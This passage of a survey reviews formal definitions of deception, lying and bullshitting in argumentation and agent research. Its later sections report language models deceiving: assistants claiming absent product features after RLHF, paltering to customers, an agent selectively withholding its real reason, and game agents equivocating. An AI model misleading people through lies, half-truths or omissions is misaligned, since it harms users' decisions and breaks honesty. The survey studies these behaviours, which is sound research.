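- A credible claim has a conclusion the speaker believes, for the reasons given.
- A misleading claim has a conclusion the speaker believes, but for other reasons.
- An incredible claim has a conclusion that holds on some ways of settling the speaker's conflicting beliefs, but not on all.
- An incorrect claim has a conclusion that the speaker's beliefs never support, though it is consistent with them.
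- A false claim has a conclusion that contradicts the speaker's beliefs.

Sakama advises a player who wants to win to prefer credible claims, then incredible, incorrect and false ones, in that order. Misleading claims are useless for winning, since the player could reach the same conclusion honestly. Stating only the true part of B does not improve the grade of Bob's argument, because the grade depends on the conclusion, and Bob does not believe that the state will save the bank.

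Sakama's results bear on the bank example. If neither player's own rules contain an "unless" condition of the kind the prosecutor exploited, every claim in the game is credible. Players can build arguments only from rules and facts they already hold or have heard from the opponent, and without such conditions they believe whatever they can build. This supports Caminada's point about non-monotonic reasoning, but it depends on the players being unable to invent facts, and real liars often invent them.

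The other result is that an honest player who knows everything the opponent knows, and more, always wins. Sakama infers that a better-informed player has no reason to be dishonest. This is consistent with Bob knowing more than Alex and still deceiving him. An honest player in a debate game wins by defending something they believe, but Bob wants Alex to accept something that Bob himself rejects. His extra knowledge helps him do that, because he knows what to leave out.

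### A target who can voice suspicion

*On a Formal Treatment of Deception in Argumentative Dialogues* (Takahashi and Yokohama, 2016) describes a protocol that lets players challenge each other about hidden arguments. Each player has their own framework and a prediction of the other's. Players can assert an argument or "suspect" one, which means accusing the other player of using it while hiding another argument. The accused player must immediately give an excuse, which is an argument that attacks the one they are accused of hiding. The protocol counts a player with no excuse as dishonest, even if they were honest.

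An argument is dishonest if the speaker does not accept it in their own framework. It is suspicious if the hearer predicts that the speaker does not accept it. A hearer may therefore fail to suspect a careful deceiver's dishonest arguments, or may suspect many arguments from an honest speaker.

In their example, Alice wants a fellow student to apply to Professor Charlie's laboratory. She knows that Charlie is both generous and strict, and that the other student likes generous professors and dislikes strict ones. She says they should apply because Charlie is generous. The other student knows that she knows about the strictness, and accuses her of hiding it. Takahashi and Yokohama describe three ways the conversation might go on:

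- **Exposed:** Alice says Charlie isn't strict, because she got an excellent grade for a rather poor report. The other student accuses her of hiding the fact that many students failed. She has no reply, and the dialogue ends.
- **Honest:** Alice says the other student should apply even though Charlie is strict, because of what Charlie can do for their promotion. She accepts this argument herself, and it clears her.
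- **Undetected:** Alice talks about her grade, and on hearing about the failures she says that this is only a rumour and everybody passed. She has an argument against this too, but the other student doesn't know that. Both her excuses are dishonest, and both escape.

Alice could have given the argument about promotion in the "exposed" version too. But by the time she needs it, the protocol requires her to answer the accusation about failures, which the promotion argument doesn't address. Even if she clears her name, she might not persuade the other student, who may have their own further arguments against applying.

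The opening remark about generosity is honest in all three versions. Alice has the promotion argument, so she accepts that the other student should apply even when she takes the strictness into account. But she hid an argument that attacks what she said, which fits Takahashi and Yokohama's informal description of deception. The working definition handles this better because it applies to a particular belief. Alice does not deceive the student about whether to apply, since she thinks they should. If she also intends them to believe that Charlie isn't strict, she deceives them about that.

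Takahashi and Yokohama prove that an honest speaker always has an honest excuse. Someone who accepts an argument must reject every argument that attacks it, and must therefore accept some argument against each attack. The proof assumes that the hearer never credits the speaker with an argument the speaker doesn't have, though a suspicious hearer might well do so. Without this assumption, if Alice had never heard of any failures, she could face an accusation she couldn't answer. Takahashi and Yokohama leave such cases to later work.

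They also show that a dishonest speaker can clear herself if she has a reply to every objection her opponent might raise, even if she does not accept some of those replies herself. It is less clear when dishonesty helps the speaker. A later simulation study, *Evaluation of Dishonest Argumentation based on an Opponent Model*, found that dishonest arguments affected the chances of persuading an opponent, but found no relationship between the agents' initial arguments and how a dialogue ended.

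### Building a credible story

Under questioning, a deceiver has to keep many answers consistent. Sarkadi, McBurney and Parsons modelled this in 2019 as an interrogation in which the deceiver's ulterior goal is for the interrogator to accept the story that emerges from their dialogue. Sarkadi summarises the model in the handbook edited by Castagna and colleagues. The deceiver and the interrogator both build stories from arguments with the structure described by the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, which consists of a claim, the evidence for it, and some backing for the step from evidence to claim. Each also has a model of the other, which contains the simple arguments the other knows and what attacks or backs them.

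The deceiver uses this model to judge what the interrogator will find credible. Suppose a suspect wants to claim to have been at the cinema on the night of a burglary. If the suspect thinks the interrogator knows the cinema was closed, the suspect needs a different story. If the interrogator knows only that the suspect loves films, the story is more believable. The deceiver here cares about the truth mainly because the interrogator might already know it.

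Of the three models Sarkadi compares in the chapter, only this one represents storytelling or the detection of deception. Unlike the BMW model, however, it leaves out uncertainty and has no implementation. Sarkadi also notes that all three models focus on direct conversation and leave out how a deceiver might use the surroundings, for example by planting a cinema ticket.

Rato, Ravenet and colleagues (2017), in *Strategically Misleading the User*, built an interrogation game with an agent called the Deceptive Virtual Suspect. Its memory holds the real story as a series of events, each with details such as a time, a place and the people present. The story's author marks how compromising each event is. The agent also keeps a record of what each questioner probably knows. When a player asks who was with it just before a murder, the agent can copy the real event and replace the murderer with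 someone harmless. It ranks possible replacements by how compromising they are, how well they fit the context, and whether the questioner already knows about them. It can also hide the compromising detail. In a preliminary experiment, the agent's behaviour differed significantly depending on how players questioned it, but the paper doesn't report how often players believed it.

### Choosing which objections count

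An agent may be able to get its way even when everyone has heard every argument. *Choosing the Lens* (Sadowski and Chudziak, 2026) considers the sponsor of a technical change to an online service. Performance reviewers care most about speed, reliability reviewers about stability, and finance reviewers about cost. The sponsor cannot change the facts or the reviewers' priorities, but may be able to influence which reviews take place.

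In a small formal example, the sponsor wants the group to accept an argument t. Two arguments attack it: a, which comes from the same perspective as t, and b, which comes from another. Only b attacks a, so anyone who uses b to defeat a must reject t as well. As long as all perspectives count, t fails, however the group ranks them. If the sponsor can silence the perspective that t and a share, a can no longer attack t. An argument d, from a third perspective, defeats b, so t is accepted. Oddly, the sponsor wins by silencing the perspective that t came from. This works because an argument from a silenced perspective loses only its power to attack in this model, so t can still be accepted.

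Sadowski and Chudziak prove that deciding whether any such choice will work is NP-complete under a standard way of evaluating arguments, when some perspectives are compulsory. This puts it among the hardest problems whose solutions are easy to check. The result concerns the worst case, and a sponsor with three review panels can try every combination. Sadowski and Chudziak call the move manipulation, but it need not be deception. A sponsor who thinks the change is good is only trying to win approval for it. Under the working definition, the sponsor deceives the group only if the sponsor intends it to believe something the sponsor thinks is false.

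### Whether the working definition covers truthful deception

The working definition covers Bob's disclosure. Suppose Bob owns shares in Hortis and wants to sell them to Alex. He believes that the state will not save the bank, but he intends Alex to believe that it will, so that Alex will buy the shares. The definition sets no condition on Bob's words, so he deceives Alex whether he lies or not, and it doesn't matter that the minister really was on television. Caminada uses "deception" more narrowly, for misleading people with correct information, and treats lying as a separate kind of dishonesty.

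The false belief comes from accepting B. When Alex rejects A, he gives up a belief that Bob thinks is true, but he doesn't yet gain one that Bob thinks is false. If Bob had merely pointed out that the report on the bank's investments came from an unreliable newspaper, Alex might have dropped A and been left with no opinion, and the working definition would not apply. Sakama's *Dishonest Reasoning by Abduction* similarly distinguishes leading someone to deduce a wrong conclusion from preventing them from finding a correct explanation, and counts withholding information as a means to both. The working definition includes the second only if the deceiver intends the target to settle on a wrong explanation instead.

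Some recent research on language models also holds that truthful statements can be deceptive. Saad and colleagues list "truthful misdirection" and "misleading emphasis" among the tactics of players who openly share facts to undermine others. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026) distinguishes between fabrication, omission and "pragmatic distortion", in which a technically true statement misleads through framing, emphasis or implication. Bob's remark involves both omission and pragmatic distortion, since he leaves out C and relies on what the minister's promise will suggest to Alex.

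*Trilemma* (2026) studies how agents choose between honesty, confidentiality and finishing a task. In one case, an agent running on DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave colleagues true reasons why it suited a piece of work but left out a personal reason. Its reasoning beforehand included "I'm not fabricating facts; I'm selecting true facts." Under the working definition, this is deception if the agent intended its colleagues to think those were its real reasons and had a further purpose in doing so.

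Evaluators who look only for false statements will miss such cases. The grading instructions in *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026) define a false assertion as a false statement of fact, and exclude omissions and selective quotation of true facts. A grader following them would find no false assertion in Bob's remark about the minister. The exclusion is reasonable for that category, because a grader can check a statement against the documents. To catch Bob, the grader would also need to know that he had C and why he withheld it.

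## How deception is separated from lying and bullshitting

Bob deceives Alex with a true remark about the minister, so deceiving must differ from lying. Panisson and colleagues, a group that included Sarkadi, tried in 2018 to state the difference in a form that a program could use. They also defined bullshitting, a notion that the philosopher Harry Frankfurt made famous. Their definitions come to this, where a is the speaker and b the listener:

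- a lies to b by telling b that p while believing that p is false.
- a bullshits to b by telling b that p while having no belief about whether p is true.
- a deceives b by telling b that p while believing that p is false, because a wants b to conclude c and believes that b would infer c from p.

### The dealer and the Renault

One example is a dealer selling a Renault. He lies when he tells the buyer that the car is safe, because he believes it isn't. He bullshits when he says that it is fast, because he has no idea whether it is. He expects both statements to make the buyer want the car, and he deceives the buyer by making them.

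According to Panisson and colleagues, a deceiver needs a theory of mind and an ulterior goal, whereas liars and bullshitters need neither. In the example of the car dealer, the ulterior goal is the sale. A programmer can check whether the dealer has lied by comparing his statement with his beliefs about the car, but checking whether he is deceiving anyone also requires looking at his model of the buyer and at what he wants.

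This is convenient for anyone building such a program, but it relies on a very minimal notion of lying. Many philosophers hold that a liar must intend the listener to believe the lie. If they are right, every liar intends to influence someone else's beliefs, and theory of mind separates deceiving from lying much less sharply than Panisson and colleagues suppose.

### Lying and bullshitting as formulas

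Caminada had written similar definitions in 2009, but in terms of knowledge rather than belief. In his formulas, K_a(p) means that a knows that p:

- Lying: a utters p, and K_a(¬p).
- Bullshitting: a utters p, and neither K_a(p) nor K_a(¬p).

Defining lying and bullshitting in terms of knowledge has odd results, because nobody can know something that is false. Suppose the dealer thinks the Renault is unsafe but says that it is safe, and it is in fact safe. By these definitions he has not lied, because he doesn't know that the car is unsafe, but he has bullshitted, because he doesn't know that it is safe either. A dealer who sincerely but mistakenly calls an unsafe car safe is also a bullshitter. Definitions in terms of belief avoid both results.

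Caminada later loosens "knowledge" to mean a belief that the speaker can defend against objections. This makes bullshit a matter of degree. Alex's claim that Hortis is close to bankruptcy is more bullshit than the same claim from Bob, because Alex has never heard of the minister's promise and could not answer someone who brought it up.

Sakama, Caminada and Herzig (2014), in *A Formal Account of Dishonesty*, went back to belief and built a logic that also covers intention and communication. C_ab(p) means that a communicates p to b, I_a(p) means that a intends p, and ∧ means "and". They define sincere communication alongside the dishonest kinds:

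| Kind | Formula |
|---|---|
| Sincere communication | C_ab(p) ∧ B_a(p) |
| Intentional sincere communication | C_ab(p) ∧ B_a(p) ∧ I_a(B_b(p)) |
| Lie | C_ab(p) ∧ B_a(¬p) ∧ I_a(B_b(p)) |
| Bullshit | C_ab(p) ∧ ¬B_a(p) ∧ ¬B_a(¬p) |
| Intentional bullshit | C_ab(p) ∧ ¬B_a(p) ∧ ¬B_a(¬p) ∧ I_a(B_b(p)) |

Their definition of lying requires the speaker to intend the hearer to believe the statement, a condition that Panisson and colleagues leave out. This condition keeps jokes and metaphors from counting as lies, since a joker does not expect anyone to believe the joke. A bullshitter may or may not have this intention. A salesperson on commission who knows nothing about a product but calls it excellent wants the customer to believe it. A financial adviser paid by the hour may not mind what the client believes about a stock, as long as the client thinks the advice is expert.

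Sakama and colleagues prove that whenever a tells b that p and intends b to believe it, a is communicating sincerely, lying or bullshitting. Either a believes p, a believes that p is false, or a believes neither, and these cases match the three intentional formulas in that order. The cases can't overlap, because the logic assumes that nobody's beliefs contradict each other. The list is complete without deception, so anyone who deceives by saying something they want the listener to believe must also be doing one of these three things.

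The boundaries are harder to draw when a speaker makes more than one claim. If the dealer says that the Renault is "safe and fast", the whole statement is a lie, because he believes one half of it is false. Two claims that are each bullshit can also form a lie when combined. Suppose he doesn't know whether the car is safe or whether it is fast, but he is sure that no car at that price is both. Each claim alone is bullshit, but together they are a lie, because he believes they aren't both true.

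Statements about one's own beliefs also complicate the distinction. In this logic people always know what they believe, so nobody can bullshit about it. If a dealer has no opinion on the Renault's speed but wants the buyer to accept what he says, he is bullshitting when he says "it's fast" and lying when he says "I believe it's fast". Philosophers of language often assume that asserting something also expresses a belief in it. If so, the dealer who says "it's fast" also expresses a belief he doesn't have, and if he wants the buyer to accept that he has it, he is lying about himself while bullshitting about the car.

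### A lie with an objective

People usually lie for a reason, and Sakama and colleagues add the reason to the logic. By their definition, a lies to b about p with an objective c if all of the following hold:

- a intends b to believe c: I_a(B_b(c)).
- a does not believe that b already believes c: ¬B_a(B_b(c)).
- a believes that b would infer c from p: B_a(B_b(p → c)).
- a believes that p is false: B_a(¬p).
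- a communicates p to b: C_ab(p).

They illustrate this with a salesperson who wants a customer to buy a product. The salesperson thinks the customer will buy it if its quality is high, believes that its quality is not high, and says that it is. Here p is "the quality is high". Their symbol for c is "buy", but c has to be something the customer believes, so it presumably stands for something like "I will buy this".

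This salesperson could be the one selling the Renault, because the definition includes the same false statement, model of the customer and further aim that Panisson and colleagues use to define deception. They call this "deception", while the other group calls it a "lie with an objective".

Part of the remaining disagreement is over the word "deceive". Sakama and colleagues, like Mahon, treat it as a success verb. They define deception by lying as a lie that brings about the listener's belief, and they allow for a listener who already held the false belief and keeps it because of the lie. On this definition, if the customer laughs and walks out, the salesperson has told a lie with an objective but has deceived nobody. For Panisson and colleagues, the sales pitch is deceptive even if the customer doesn't believe it.

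Another difference is the condition that the customer does not already believe c. Sakama and colleagues include it because a speaker who thinks the customer already believes c has no motive to lie. The 2019 model's "Unknown Unknown" precondition is similar but stricter, and concerns what Ivan actually believes rather than what Donald thinks Ivan believes.

Theory of mind and a goal don't separate deceiving from lying, because a lie told to get something involves both and is still a lie in any ordinary sense. These features only separate such lies from lies considered without any motive.

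A lie with an objective need not be a lie under Sakama and colleagues' own formula for lying, because it does not require the speaker a to intend that the hearer b believe the statement p. In their example, a woman gets a call from a salesperson and falsely says that she has something on the stove. She wants the caller to believe that she can't talk, but she may not care whether the caller believes that she is cooking.

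### Whether a deceiver must say something false

Panisson and colleagues' formal definition of deception requires the speaker to believe that the statement is false. This rules out truthful deception, including Bob's. It also rules out half of their own example, because the dealer does not believe that "the Renault is fast" is false.

One could defend the example by treating "safe and fast" as a single claim, which is a lie. But suppose the dealer has just bought the Renault at auction and knows nothing about its safety either. He says that it is safe and fast, with the same model of the buyer and the same hope of a sale. He doesn't believe that anything he says is false, so under the formal definition he deceives nobody, which seems wrong. Sakama and colleagues have a separate formula for deception by bullshitting, in which intentional bullshit brings about the listener's belief. They also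 describe earlier work on fraud by Firozabadi and colleagues, who count an agent as deceptive if it makes another agent believe a proposition about which it has no belief itself.

Caminada and Panisson et al. both wrote for designers of software agents, but they used "deception" for nearly opposite things. Caminada's deceiver says only true things, while deception in Panisson et al.'s formula requires saying something the speaker believes is false.

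The working definition, which Sarkadi and colleagues published a year after the Renault example, avoids this conflict because it sets no condition on what the deceiver says. The dealer from the auction has no opinion on the Renault's speed, so he can't deceive the buyer about that. But he probably also intends the buyer to think that he knows the car, which he believes is false, so under this definition he is deceiving the buyer about himself.

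Lying and bullshitting, then, describe how a statement relates to the speaker's beliefs, whereas deception describes what the speaker is trying to do to the listener's beliefs. A single remark can be described in both ways, as the dealer's remarks show:

| What the dealer thinks of his statement | He intends a false belief | He does not |
|---|---|---|
| It is true | "It has a new clutch", so that the buyer will think the whole car is sound | "It has a new clutch", because the buyer asked |
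| He has no belief | "It's fast", so that the buyer will think he knows the car | "It's fast", to fill a silence |
| It is false | "It's safe", to a trusting buyer | "It's safe", to an inspector who has just failed the car in front of him |

Deception can therefore overlap with lying and bullshitting. A deceiver may lie or bullshit, but may also use true statements, silence or an ordinary habit such as drinking tea every day. People also sometimes lie or bullshit without deceiving anyone.

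Sakama and colleagues treat lying and bullshitting as means to an objective. They advise dishonest agents never to lie if bullshitting would work, never to do either if withholding information would work, and to prefer a half-truth to all of these. They also advise telling the smallest lie that will work, so a salesperson who can make the sale with "high quality" should not add "valuable". Their reasons are partly moral and partly practical, since a smaller lie is harder to detect and brings less punishment. They suggest that an agent caught telling a half-truth can perhaps still be trusted not to lie.

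The half-truth with an objective comes closest to the working definition. John wants Mary to marry him, so he truthfully tells her that he has a permanent job but doesn't mention that the company is nearly bankrupt. He wants her to infer that he has a stable income, which he believes is false, and so decide to marry him. Here the true statement, the false belief and the further goal are separate. In the salesperson's case, the false belief is easy to overlook because it is the same as the false statement.

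### Lies that nobody is meant to believe

In the table's inspector example, the dealer says "it's safe" to an inspector who has just failed the car. The dealer knows the car failed, so he presumably doesn't intend to deceive the inspector. If his statement is still a lie, then lying doesn't require an intention to deceive, and the thin definition used by Panisson and colleagues is defensible.

Philosophers call a lie bald-faced when both the speaker and the audience know that the statement is false. In a well-known case from Thomas Carson, a student has been caught cheating and everyone involved knows it, but the dean never punishes students who do not confess. The student tells the dean, "I didn't cheat." The student has no hope of changing the dean's mind and wants only to avoid confessing. Carson and Roy Sorensen both conclude that one can lie without intending to deceive.

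Sakama and colleagues borrow a similar case from Mahon. A crime boss has discovered that one of his men is an undercover FBI agent, but the agent doesn't know he has been found out. The boss tells him that there are no informants in the organisation. The boss can't hope that the agent will believe this, but he can hope that the agent will think the boss believes it. Sakama and colleagues cover this case with a second formula, which replaces I_a(B_b(p)) with I_a(B_b(B_a(p))). The second formula doesn't cover the student's case, because the dean knows that the student knows the truth.

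The logic of Sakama and colleagues has no category for the student's denial. The denial is neither sincere nor bullshit, because the student believes it is false. It isn't a lie either, because both formulas for lying require an intention about the dean's beliefs, which the student lacks. Sakama and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that some philosophers do not think a liar must intend to deceive, but they keep the requirement.

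Dropping the intention to deceive brings back the problem of jokes. Don Fallis deals with it by counting a statement as a lie only if Paul Grice's conversational rule against saying what one believes to be false is in force. The rule is suspended for comedians and actors but not for students in the dean's office, so the student lies and the comedian doesn't, although neither expects to deceive anyone. This condition fits software agents quite well. A "tell" message in a language like Jason normally counts as a sincere report, so the rule is always in force and the designer doesn't have to account for jokes.

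Defenders of the traditional view have answered in two ways. Jennifer Lackey argues that the student is deceptive, because one can deceive by concealing information as well as by causing false beliefs, and the student is concealing a confession. Others, such as Jessica Keiser, argue that the student isn't lying, because the denial isn't a real assertion. On this view, it is closer to a defendant's plea of "not guilty", a move in a procedure that everyone present understands.

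Lackey's answer uses the word "deceive" very broadly, since the dean is not missing any information about the exam. The comparison with a plea is more persuasive, but courts have an explicit convention that pleas are not testimony, and most deans' offices have no such convention. So it seems more natural to say that the student lied. Whichever view is right, the student does not deceive the dean under the working definition, because the student does not intend the dean to believe anything false.

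### Ignorance and indifference

The agent models define bullshit by ignorance, but Frankfurt regarded its essence as "this indifference to how things really are". Sakama and colleagues quote this passage and say they follow Frankfurt, but their formula requires only that the speaker believe neither p nor its negation.

The formula treats ignorance as if it were indifference to the truth. A quiz show contestant who has no idea what the capital of Australia is and guesses "Canberra" neither believes nor disbelieves the answer, so the formula classes the guess as bullshit, even though the contestant badly wants it to be true. The formula also misses indifference in a speaker who knows the truth. A dealer may know that the Renault is fast but would have said so anyway. He is sincere by the formula, but on Frankfurt's account he may be bullshitting, since bullshit need not be false and his knowledge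 has no influence on what he says.

Frankfurt also thought that all bullshitting involves an attempt to deceive. In his view, bullshitters may not want to mislead anyone about the facts, or even about what they believe, but they do misrepresent what they are trying to do. The adviser paid by the hour, for example, pretends to be trying to get the stock right. Panisson and colleagues' definition of bullshitting does not require this deception, so the quiz contestant can meet it even when everyone knows the answer is a guess.

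Other philosophers doubt that bullshitters have to be indifferent to the truth of what they say. Sakama and colleagues mention Gerald Cohen, who thought that someone who cares about the truth can still produce bullshit. Andreas Stokke and Don Fallis proposed in 2017 that bullshitters are indifferent to inquiry, the shared project of getting a question answered. A press officer who checks that every sentence of a statement is true, but chooses the sentences so that nobody learns anything, cares about truth and is still bullshitting. On Stokke and Fallis's account, a speaker can also lie and bullshit at once, whereas the logic of Sakama and colleagues makes this impossible for a single statement.

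Indifference could be added to the agent models by checking an agent's rules to see whether it would have said the same thing if it had believed otherwise. When Donald says that the BMW is safe, he is lying by the formula, but in following ASK1 he is also indifferent to the truth in something like Frankfurt's sense, since he would have said it whatever he believed. He does pay attention to the truth under ASK2, where he answers honestly if deception looks too risky.

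### Measuring indifference in language models

With a language model, nobody wrote the rule, so researchers have to look for indifference in a large number of statements. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, propose a Bullshit Index for this purpose. For each statement they record the probability x that the model assigns to its being true, and whether the model claims that it is true or false. The index is

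BI = 1 − |r|, where r = ((m₁ − m₀) / s) × √(k(1 − k))

Here m₁ is the average of x over the statements the model claims are true, m₀ is the average over those it claims are false, s is the standard deviation of x, and k is the share of statements it claims are true. The number r is a correlation between belief and claim. The index is near 0 when the model's claims depend closely on its beliefs and near 1 when they hardly depend on them.

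Suppose a dealer has ten cars and thinks that five of them each have a 90 per cent chance of being safe and the other five each have a 10 per cent chance. If he reports honestly on all ten, r is 1 and the index is 0. If he says the opposite of what he thinks about every car, r is −1 and the index is again 0. Liang and colleagues therefore use the sign of r to tell sincerity from systematic lying.

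Most liars are not so systematic. Suppose the dealer calls nine of the cars safe and admits that one of the bad ones isn't. Then m₁ is about 0.54, m₀ is 0.1, s is 0.4 and k is 0.9, so r is about 0.33 and the index is about 0.67. The dealer scores as largely indifferent to the truth, although by the definitions of Panisson and colleagues he has told four lies and no bullshit. If he called all ten safe, the index would be undefined, because he would have made no claims of "false" to average. Because the index measures a pattern, it is closer to Frankfurt's notion than a formula for single statements can be, but it can't separate a bullshitter from an ordinary liar who also tells the truth when it suits him.

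Liang and colleagues used the index to study reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method of training a model to give answers that people rate highly. They took two small models from 2023 and 2024 and had them act as shopping assistants in 1,200 scenarios. A customer who can see only the prices asks for some feature, such as an OLED screen. The researchers made three versions of each scenario, in which the assistant's private information says that the cheapest item has the feature, lacks it, or leaves the matter open. Another language model then judged what the assistant had claimed. The percentages below are the share of replies that claimed the feature was present:

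| Private information | Llama-3-8b before RLHF | Llama-3-8b after | Llama-2-7b before | Llama-2-7b after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature present | 87.5 | 97.8 | 76.5 | 94.5 |
| Feature not specified | 20.9 | 84.5 | 22.3 | 79.1 |
| Feature absent | 11.8 | 67.9 | 18.8 | 70.9 |

If the assistant believes its private information, a positive claim about an absent feature is a lie under the agent models' definitions, and one about an unspecified feature is bullshit. Liang and colleagues call both "deceptive" claims. Training steeply raised the rates of both, and the Bullshit Index rose by 0.285. Their measurements suggest that training did not make the models much more confused about the products, and that it changed the models' claims more than their estimates of what was true.

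Liang and colleagues also classify misleading language differently from the agent models. They count paltering, the use of true statements to mislead, as a type of bullshit, while Caminada would call it deception and Sakama and colleagues would call it a half-truth. Their other types of bullshit are empty rhetoric, "weasel words" that avoid a firm claim, and unverified claims. In one exchange, a customer wanted an OLED television. Before the training, the assistant answered that two of the televisions had no panel type listed. Afterwards, it said that the same two "could potentially deliver" a superior picture with deeper blacks.

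After RLHF, paltering became the most harmful type. Liang and colleagues estimated how much each type reduced the benefit customers got from their purchases, on a scale derived from the customers' decisions. The estimated loss from paltering grew from 0.49 to 0.89, while the loss from unverified claims changed little, from 0.58 to 0.53. This counts against the advice Sakama and colleagues give to dishonest agents, at least where it relies on half-truths being kinder to the listener, since the true part of a half-truth doesn't help a customer who buys the wrong vacuum cleaner because of it.

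These estimates depend on a language model's judgement of which replies were paltering. People making the same judgements agreed with one another only slightly more often than chance, although the model matched the majority view in 70 to 90 per cent of cases. The steep rises in the table are more reliable, since it is much easier to judge whether a reply claims that a television has an OLED screen.

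In another test, with 2,400 scenarios and 100 assistant roles, Liang and colleagues told models to serve both the user and an institution whose interests conflicted with the user's. All four types of bullshit became more common. But the index and the types don't show whether a model intends anyone to believe anything. Liang and colleagues infer a model's "effective intent" from the outcomes it favours, which is a much weaker basis for attributing intent than the explicit desires of a BDI agent.

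Models that do have a reason to deceive also seem to avoid plain lies. In *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, Milkowski and Weninger (2026) had language-model agents play *Among Us*, a game in which some players have a secret hostile role. The agents mostly deceived by equivocating. They equivocated more under social pressure, but this rarely helped them win. Equivocal answers are hard to represent in the agent models because the speaker may believe an answer on one reading and disbelieve it on another, while the models' formulas assign each message a single meaning.

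### Deception as a strategy in a population

*The Triangles of Dishonesty* (Sarkadi and Lewis, 2024) models how lies, bullshit and deception evolve in societies of agents. In its deception game, which Song and colleagues later put on networks, deceivers may send true information as well as false, so the 2018 requirement of a false statement no longer applies.

Its deceivers, truth-tellers and investigators play for an advantage over one another, so whatever one player gains the other loses. In the standard setting, exploiting a truth-teller is worth 0.5 and investigating costs 0.25. If deceiving costs 0.4, the results are:

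- A deceiver beats a truth-teller by 0.1, which is the benefit of 0.5 minus the cost of deceiving.
- A truth-teller beats an investigator by 0.25, because both are honest and only the investigator pays for checking.
- An investigator beats a deceiver by 0.15, which is the difference between their costs.

Each strategy beats one of the others and loses to the third, as in rock-paper-scissors, so the most common strategy in the population tends to change in a repeating cycle. But deceivers beat both other types if the payoff deduction for deceiving is less than 0.25, and truth-tellers do if it is more than 0.5.

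Song and colleagues add a penalty for exposure by multiplying the deceiver's result against an investigator by one minus the penalty. When the cost of deceiving is 0.4, that result is a loss of 0.15, and a penalty of 0.8 shrinks the loss to 0.03. The penalty therefore reduces the deceiver's loss whenever deceiving costs more than investigating, which may be why they found that raising it did not make truth-telling stable.

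According to Song and colleagues, Sarkadi and Lewis found that deception becomes evolutionarily stable only when agents care about doing better than others, not when they care only about their own payoffs. But the agents in their game have no beliefs, so the same payoffs could describe pickpockets, their victims and the police, and the game can't show whether deception differs from lying.

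## What the deceiver must believe and what the target must come to believe

Unlike Sarkadi and Lewis's game, the working definition depends on what the deceiver believes and on what the target is meant to believe.

### A deceiver who is mistaken, undecided or unsure

In Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall*, soldiers want a prisoner to tell them where his comrade Gris is hiding. The prisoner thinks Gris is with his cousins outside the town. He tells the soldiers Gris is in the cemetery, because he likes the idea of them searching among the graves. But Gris has moved to the cemetery without the prisoner's knowledge, and the soldiers find him there.

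Under the working definition, the prisoner deceives the soldiers because he wants them to believe something he thinks is false, with the further aim of making them look ridiculous. The traditional definition in Mahon's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also requires the target's belief to be false, so under that definition he does not deceive them. The traditional definition is closer to ordinary speech, since it would be odd to say that the prisoner had deceived people who went straight to the right place. The working definition better describes what he was trying to do. It is also easier to apply to a program, because a researcher can inspect the deceiver's beliefs without checking whether the target's belief is false.

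A deceiver may also have no opinion on whether the claim is true. In a case from Bas van Fraassen, Michael has no idea what condition a bridge is in but convinces Gertrude that it is safe when it is dangerous. Carson would count this as deception, because he requires only that the claim be false and that the deceiver not believe it. Under the working definition, Michael does not deceive Gertrude about the bridge. He may still deceive her about himself, like the dealer who bought his Renault at auction, if he wants her to think he knows the bridge.

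That answer doesn't help with a case from Annette Barnes. Alyce wants Evelyn to believe she is seeing a rabbit in her garden. A real but reclusive rabbit lives there, so Alyce adds a fake one to make sure. Evelyn rings to say she is looking at a rabbit, and it is the fake. Alyce can't know which one Evelyn has seen, so she doesn't believe Evelyn is wrong, and she hasn't pretended to know anything. However, Alyce probably wants Evelyn to assume that anything in the garden that looks like a rabbit is a rabbit, which Alyce believes is false. The working definition can count the case as deception if Alyce intends Evelyn to make that assumption and doesn't merely rely on her making it.

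Degrees of belief also complicate the requirement that the deceiver believe the claim is false. Suppose a mechanic tells a dealer that there is a 30 per cent chance that a car's brakes are sound, and the dealer tells the buyer that they are sound. If believing a claim false means thinking it less likely than not, the dealer believes his claim is false. But then a dealer who puts the chance at 55 per cent could say the same thing without deceiving anyone about the brakes, even though most buyers would want to know about the 45 per cent chance that they are unsound. Under a stricter threshold for disbelief, neither dealer would count as deceiving the buyer. Again, one can point to another belief that the deceiver intends to cause. Both dealers want the buyer to think there is no serious doubt about the brakes, which they both believe is false.

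The 2019 model can't represent such a dealer. None of the numbers that Sarkadi and colleagues give Donald measures how sure he is that the car is unsafe. They also give both agents a rule called negation as failure, which makes an agent treat any statement it can't derive as false. If Donald applied this rule to cars, he could never be undecided, and he would believe that the brakes were not sound even if he had never looked at them. The Jason version avoids this because an agent can leave both a statement and its negation out of its beliefs, and can reply that it doesn't know.

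So we can usually keep the condition that the deceiver "believes false" by finding some other proposition that the deceiver does disbelieve, about the evidence or about the deceiver's own knowledge. But the resulting definition can leave out the false belief that harms the target. If Gertrude falls into the river, it will be because she was wrong about the bridge, and a definition on which Michael deceived her only about himself omits that mistake.

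### Disbelieving the statement or the conclusion

When a deceiver relies on the target to draw an inference, the deceiver could disbelieve the statement, the conclusion, or both. Panisson and colleagues' 2018 formal definition requires the deceiver to disbelieve the statement. In their explanation, they write that the deceiver also disbelieves what the target ends up believing, but the formula doesn't include that condition.

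Suppose the dealer thinks the Renault is the right car for a buyer who will only drive it around a farm, but the buyer insists on a safe car. The dealer believes the car is unsafe but says it is safe, so that the buyer will conclude that he should buy it, which the dealer believes is true. Under the formula, this is deception with the purchase as its goal, but according to the prose, the dealer has not deceived the buyer about whether to buy the car.

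The 2019 model fills the gap by having Donald believe that Ivan should not buy the BMW, as well as that the BMW is unsafe. But its definition of successful deception depends only on Ivan's final conclusion. If Donald thought that Ivan should buy the car, he could lie about its safety, be believed and make the sale, and this would not count as successful deception, even though Ivan would now wrongly think that the car was safe. The working definition handles this case better than the model built on it, because it requires only that Donald want Ivan to believe "something" that Donald thinks false, and the claim about safety is enough.

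Sakama later developed a logic in which the speaker's disbelief is optional. He treats deception as an act by which one person causes another to have a false belief, and he distinguishes kinds of deception by what the speaker thinks of the words used:

- In deception by lying, the speaker believes that the statement is false. An engineer who has seen cracks in the bridge tells Gertrude that it is safe.
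- In deception by bluffing, the speaker has no belief about whether the statement is true. Michael tells her that it is safe.
- In deception by truth-telling, the speaker believes the statement. The engineer tells her that lorries have used the bridge for years, and she infers that it is safe.

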